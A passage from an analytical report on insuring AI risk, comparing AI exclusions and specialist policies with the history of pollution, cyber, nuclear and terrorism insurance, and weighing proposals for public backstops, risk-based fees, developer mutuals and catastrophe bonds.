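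Cyber insurance is a better guide than pollution insurance to how quickly specialists can learn to price AI risk. A company usually discovers a data breach within months, and a chatbot's false promise may come to light even sooner, while solvent can seep unnoticed for decades. No law has yet imposed retroactive liability for AI on the scale of Superfund. Specialist AI policies were also on sale before ISO published its AI exclusions, just as cyber policies were on sale before its cyber exclusions.

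The pollution exclusion is a better guide than the cyber exclusions to what policyholders lose when insurers exclude AI. The cyber exclusions mostly concerned data, which few people bought a CGL policy to protect. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, and cover for those two kinds of harm is the main reason to have a CGL policy. A new AI product modelled on cyber insurance could sell well and still not cover bodily injury.

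CSIS also says that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others using the same software, while a faulty AI model could cause losses for thousands of users at once. This contrast looks overstated, because the NotPetya malware spread across many companies, and CSIS itself cites the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage as an example of the pattern it fears from AI.

### AI policies now on sale

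CSIS and Leung and colleagues between them describe the main products:

- Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. A company that sells an AI tool guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re pays if the tool falls short.
- Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers liability for hallucinations (false output), underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million.
- Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million against failures such as hallucination, copyright infringement and data leaks. The cover is tied to an audit.
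- Testudo began in January 2026 and covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large businesses over their use of generative AI.
- CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its existing product lines in June 2026.

CSIS reports that any one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover from these specialists, and treats this as a sign of how small the market is. But the maximum limit is a poor guide to whether an ordinary business can buy a policy at a price it will pay. AIG's pollution limit in 1987 was $12.5 million, roughly $35 million in today's money, at a time when hardly anyone could get the cover. In today's competitive pollution market, the highest limit from a single insurer is $50 million.

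To measure the market more broadly, Leung and colleagues paired 55 AI threats, such as hallucination, deepfake fraud and "model drift" (a model getting worse as the world departs from its training data), with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs as covered, excluded, silent (the answer depends on disputed wording) or without a public position. They used AI models to find sources and check consistency. They found no public position for 969 pairs. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded.

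The study measures what insurers say publicly about their policies, not what they pay out. Coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the policy, so the paper calls its figure for cover an upper bound. The percentages also depend on which products went into the table. It has fourteen AI products and six sets of exclusions, which will tend to produce more "covered" than "excluded" results, and it counts the ISO forms as one item, the same as a start-up's policy. The results show that sellers advertise cover for a wide range of AI failures, but not that most businesses or most AI losses are covered.

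Leung and colleagues summarise a companion paper that compared the products with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products were described as covering model drift, which caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may have started with the failures that are easiest to define in a contract.

### Businesses and victims without cover

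Narrow products can leave gaps even for a business that buys several. A deepfake endorsement may pay for a company's response to a faked video of its chief executive, but whether insurance covers money an employee sent to the fraudster depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement, added to its cyber policy in 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. It would probably not cover the warehouse company, which wrote its safety report with a tool bought from a supplier. The company would also have to find out whether a policy against "AI model error" pays for an injury four months later.

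Small businesses are the most exposed. AI developers typically cap what they owe a business customer at twelve months of fees, except for copyright and similar claims, so most of the liability stays with the customer. After 1984, large waste companies could often satisfy the EPA by showing they had enough assets, but small ones were less able to. In GAO's survey, small and large companies stopped land disposal at similar rates, but the small ones were more likely to cite lack of insurance as the reason.

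The people they harm may also go uncompensated. An exclusion means the insurer no longer pays for the driver's injury, but the warehouse is still liable for it. If the warehouse has no cover and few assets, the driver can win in court and collect almost nothing. A large company could pay from its own funds, so the victims who lose most are those injured by small, uninsured firms.

Insurers reply that buyers might be worse off without exclusions. Lam claims that exclusions keep insurers in the market, and most buyers did keep their general liability cover through 1985 and 1986, but this doesn't show what insurers would have done without the pollution exclusion. Lam's argument is less convincing for AI at present, because insurers have paid few AI claims so far and many still cover the risk. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its AI exclusion.

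Insurers can more reasonably argue that the gap in cover should be shorter this time, because specialists are starting to offer AI cover, whereas nearly all the pollution specialists had just left the market in 1986. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026, and Alana McMullin, the lawyer Jergler interviewed, expects that some insurers may charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' think tank, more than 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But pollution prices rose by much more than 10%, and four in five of the companies AIG approved for pollution cover in 1987 turned the policy down.

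The most useful missing figure is the share of businesses with an AI exclusion that also hold separate AI cover, by firm size. If that share rose among small firms over the next few renewals while the price per $1,000 of cover fell, the industry's account would look right. If the only buyers were companies whose customers or lenders demand AI cover, AI insurance would be following the same pattern as pollution insurance. If sellers cut their limits because reinsurers pulled back, as AIG did in 1985, the critics would have the better case. Prices and limits would have to come from actual policies, since a policy may cap particular losses well below its advertised maximum.

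Few of these data are public. None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published claims record, and the researchers suggest that regulators collect claims data from the insurers. GAO had the same difficulty in the 1980s because insurers did not have to report pollution losses separately, so it got its figures from landfill operators.

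## Whether catastrophic AI risk is uninsurable and needs a public backstop

People give three reasons for calling AI risk uninsurable: insurers lack claims data, losses would be correlated because one cause could affect many policyholders at once, and the largest losses would exceed what private insurers could pay. Insurers can address the first problem by collecting data and the second by limiting how much of their business depends on any one AI model. The case for a public backstop, a government promise to pay or reinsure losses above what private insurers bear, rests mainly on the size of the largest losses.

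### What the insurability criteria show

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern pricing: losses should be random, fairly frequent and moderate on average, the largest possible loss should be limited, and the buyer should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two concern the market, where premiums should be affordable and coverage limits useful. The last two are that the cover should be legal and consistent with public policy.

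The Geneva Association (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI. CSIS gives two conflicting summaries of the result. In one, AI fails three criteria, including average loss, struggles with five and passes one. In the other, the three failures include loss frequency instead of average loss, and the remaining six criteria are all at risk. In its own summary, the Geneva Association highlights maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information, which supports the first list of failures.

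A short claims history is therefore not one of the three main problems. The Geneva Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. Unequal information could last longer, because a business will still know more than its insurer about how it uses AI. Correlation between losses is not a separate criterion for insurability, but it increases the maximum loss.

The Geneva Association's assessment gives only limited support for a public backstop. The association calls its ratings subjective and covers only risks to businesses, leaving risks to society for separate study. It concludes that generative AI can be insured with specialised products and better risk models.

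### Missing data

Better loss data helped the pollution market recover, but AI risk may be harder to price because the technology changes faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so claims records soon go out of date. It suggests that insurers base prices partly on performance tests of a customer's AI system.

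Insurers cover some disasters that have almost no claims history, such as nuclear accidents. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. That buys $500 million of cover, so the premium is about 0.2% of the limit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews insurers' record with nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks. Trout finds that insurers price a danger fairly well when they know about it but are unsure of its size, and badly when they haven't thought of it, as with terrorism before 2001. Missing data makes cover expensive but doesn't rule it out. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few of them to sell an AI developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300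 million of cover.

### Correlated losses

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments. Suppose a faulty update to one model costs 10,000 businesses $5 million each, or $50 billion in total. Each claim is an ordinary size for a liability insurer. But an insurer that covers 2,000 of those businesses would owe $10 billion, even if it had spread its policies across many industries.

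Insurers can limit this exposure without excluding all AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplies the model but cover the customer's own mistakes in using it. This exclusion is much narrower than ISO's CG 40 47, but it would be hard to apply. In the dock case, the insurer would have to find out whether the underlying model or the software built around it omitted the worn hinge pin from the report. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the model without that software, which works only if the customer kept logs.

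The correlation between losses is therefore a good reason for a narrow exclusion, but that exclusion would leave businesses with no cover for a failure that hits thousands of them at once.

### A hypothetical $50 billion loss

Suppose a court orders a single AI developer to pay $50 billion. The figure is illustrative, but Trout and colleagues use it as the rough point above which a risk is almost impossible to insure privately.

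OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That would pay 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. Trout estimates that no company in any industry can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which would leave $30 billion unpaid. Insurers that specialize in AI offer much lower limits, so their policies would make little difference.

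The US nuclear industry has a larger insurance arrangement than any AI developer. After an accident, the plant's own $500 million policy pays first. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of the other reactors also contribute, in yearly instalments. The American Nuclear Society puts the two layers combined at about $16.1 billion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives more than $16 billion. Trout and colleagues put the operators' layer at about $13 billion, which is lower than those totals imply. If AI developers had the same two layers, about $34 billion of the loss would remain uncovered.

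Yet a $50 billion loss would take less than 5% of the surplus of US property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe. Trout puts that surplus at about $1.1 trillion. But it also has to support every home, car and hurricane policy, so insurers will commit only a little of it to one poorly understood risk. They retreated from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the industry had far more capital than the value of the property destroyed, about $42 billion in 2026 dollars.

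Covering a loss on the scale of Covid-19 would exhaust the private capital of the whole insurance industry. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States, about nine times the insurers' surplus. Many experts worry that AI could help someone start a pandemic deliberately.

A rich developer could pay much of a smaller loss itself. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but judged in 2025 that an unexpected $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt several smaller developers. Compensation for the victims of a $50 billion disaster might therefore depend more on which developer's model caused it than on insurance.

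### The nuclear and terrorism schemes

The usual model for a backstop is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed when private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. The act caps a reactor owner's liability at the most insurance the industry can get, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects owners from damage awards above the cap (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

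The act commits Congress only to consider paying victims more once the industry's money runs out, although CSIS and Trout and colleagues both describe the government as the next layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that if the operators' layer runs out, Congress "is committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required". Congress has not promised any amount, so in the $50 billion example, the victims' last $34 billion would depend on a later political decision.

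Every US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson scheme covers the claims. Victims can therefore still be compensated, at least up to the scheme's cap. When insurers excluded pollution in 1986, no comparable scheme was in place.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI and introduce it in stages. The first stage would be to collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers are excluding. Private insurers would then pay roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. If the pool held $20 billion, the public would pay $29.5 billion of the $50 billion loss.

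Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance and choose who certifies one. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether the NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. Defining the event would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses.

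The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, described by Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), is the other common model. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and bear losses up to a deductible, and after an extreme attack the government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial premiums. If losses exceed the threshold, taxpayers could bear more of the cost.

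Carpenter and colleagues most want to copy the scheme's yearly exercise, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. A similar exercise for AI would give insurers and Congress loss estimates before any catastrophe. It would also be cheap, since the whole terrorism scheme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. This proposal seems the easiest to justify because it commits no public money to paying claims.

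### A government fee based on risk

Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure AI developers directly. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each disaster in regular surveys.

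Developers have a reason to give low estimates, because their answers could affect their fees. Trout would therefore pay respondents using a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research, and public top-ups would be larger for projects that several developers chose to support.

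The survey is meant to make the fee depend on risk. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because the government based them on a plant's power output, so an operator could not pay less by running the plant more safely. But if experts know little about the chance of a disaster, their honest answers will be guesses, and a developer could pay far too much or too little. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

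### Whether public money makes developers careless

A developer that expects the government to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism scheme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Trout argues that much of this problem already exists, because governments cannot credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe and developers therefore have a free implicit backstop. A formal scheme could at least charge them and set safety conditions.

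CSIS also reports an objection from the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, its backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That reply seems inadequate, because the promise of a backstop could make developers less careful even if the government never paid a claim.

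Pollution provides some evidence on this point. Because insurance for underground fuel tanks was scarce, many states set up public funds to pay for cleaning up leaks. Michigan moved from such a fund to private insurance in the 1990s. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), which Trout cites, the economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records from individual sites to study a change like this, and estimated that private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Unlike the public fund, private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

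The study is good evidence against a public fund that charges everyone alike, but it is less informative about one that charges by risk, as Trout proposes. Tanks are also a poor guide to rare AI disasters. They are numerous and leak often, and an insurer can check a tank's age and construction. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have only a handful of customers, no comparable losses to study, and no signs of risk that are as simple to check.

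### Whether insurers can judge the risk

Private insurers may not price AI risk well either, as Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to CSIS's summary of their case, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance the criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find it very hard to judge how risky a particular AI developer is.

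Trout replies that a government agency would find this just as hard, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Insurers can also refuse cover unless a customer takes specific precautions, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size and markets would discourage it from deploying AI too widely.

The last of these replies is a large concession. A developer can't lower a premium based on size by being more careful, which is the same weakness Trout found in the nuclear fees. Such a premium might reduce the use of risky AI without making AI safer. Trout works at the AI insurer AIUC, which could gain from a law requiring developers to buy cover, although other organisations funded the research.

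### A mutual or catastrophe bonds

Trout's preferred law would require each of the few leading developers to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover from an insurer it did not own by itself. Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers, as nuclear operators already have. To encourage this, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurance companies run a pool if the developers did not form a mutual. Members of a mutual have a reason to check each other's safety because they all pay for a disaster.

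A mutual of AI developers could make a catastrophe less likely, but it would probably have too few members to pay for a $50 billion loss. In the nuclear industry's second layer, roughly a hundred reactors would each contribute about $156 million. Five AI developers would owe $10 billion each, possibly just as the disaster was scaring off their customers and investors.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up cash and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their cash if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for AI, with safer developers paying investors less. It assumes that five developers each pay about $10 million a year, and that investors want a yearly return of 10% to 14% of the sum at risk. The bonds would then raise $350 million to $500 million at first, and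 perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within several years. Even $5 billion would cover only a tenth of the $50 billion loss.

Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. AI Frontiers concedes that an AI disaster probably would, so investors could lose money on the bonds and their AI shares at the same time. It suggests they protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Trout and colleagues add that buyers would still need someone to assess each developer's risk, so the bonds don't avoid the problem Schwarcz and Wolff raise.

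The private routes could cover many losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars and some in the low billions. For a $50 billion loss, either a public backstop could pay or victims would be left to recover what they could from the developer.

No scheme can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout accepts that governments could not pay either. For this risk, the fee in the 2024 proposal would work as a tax on dangerous development, and its value would depend on whether it made developers more careful.
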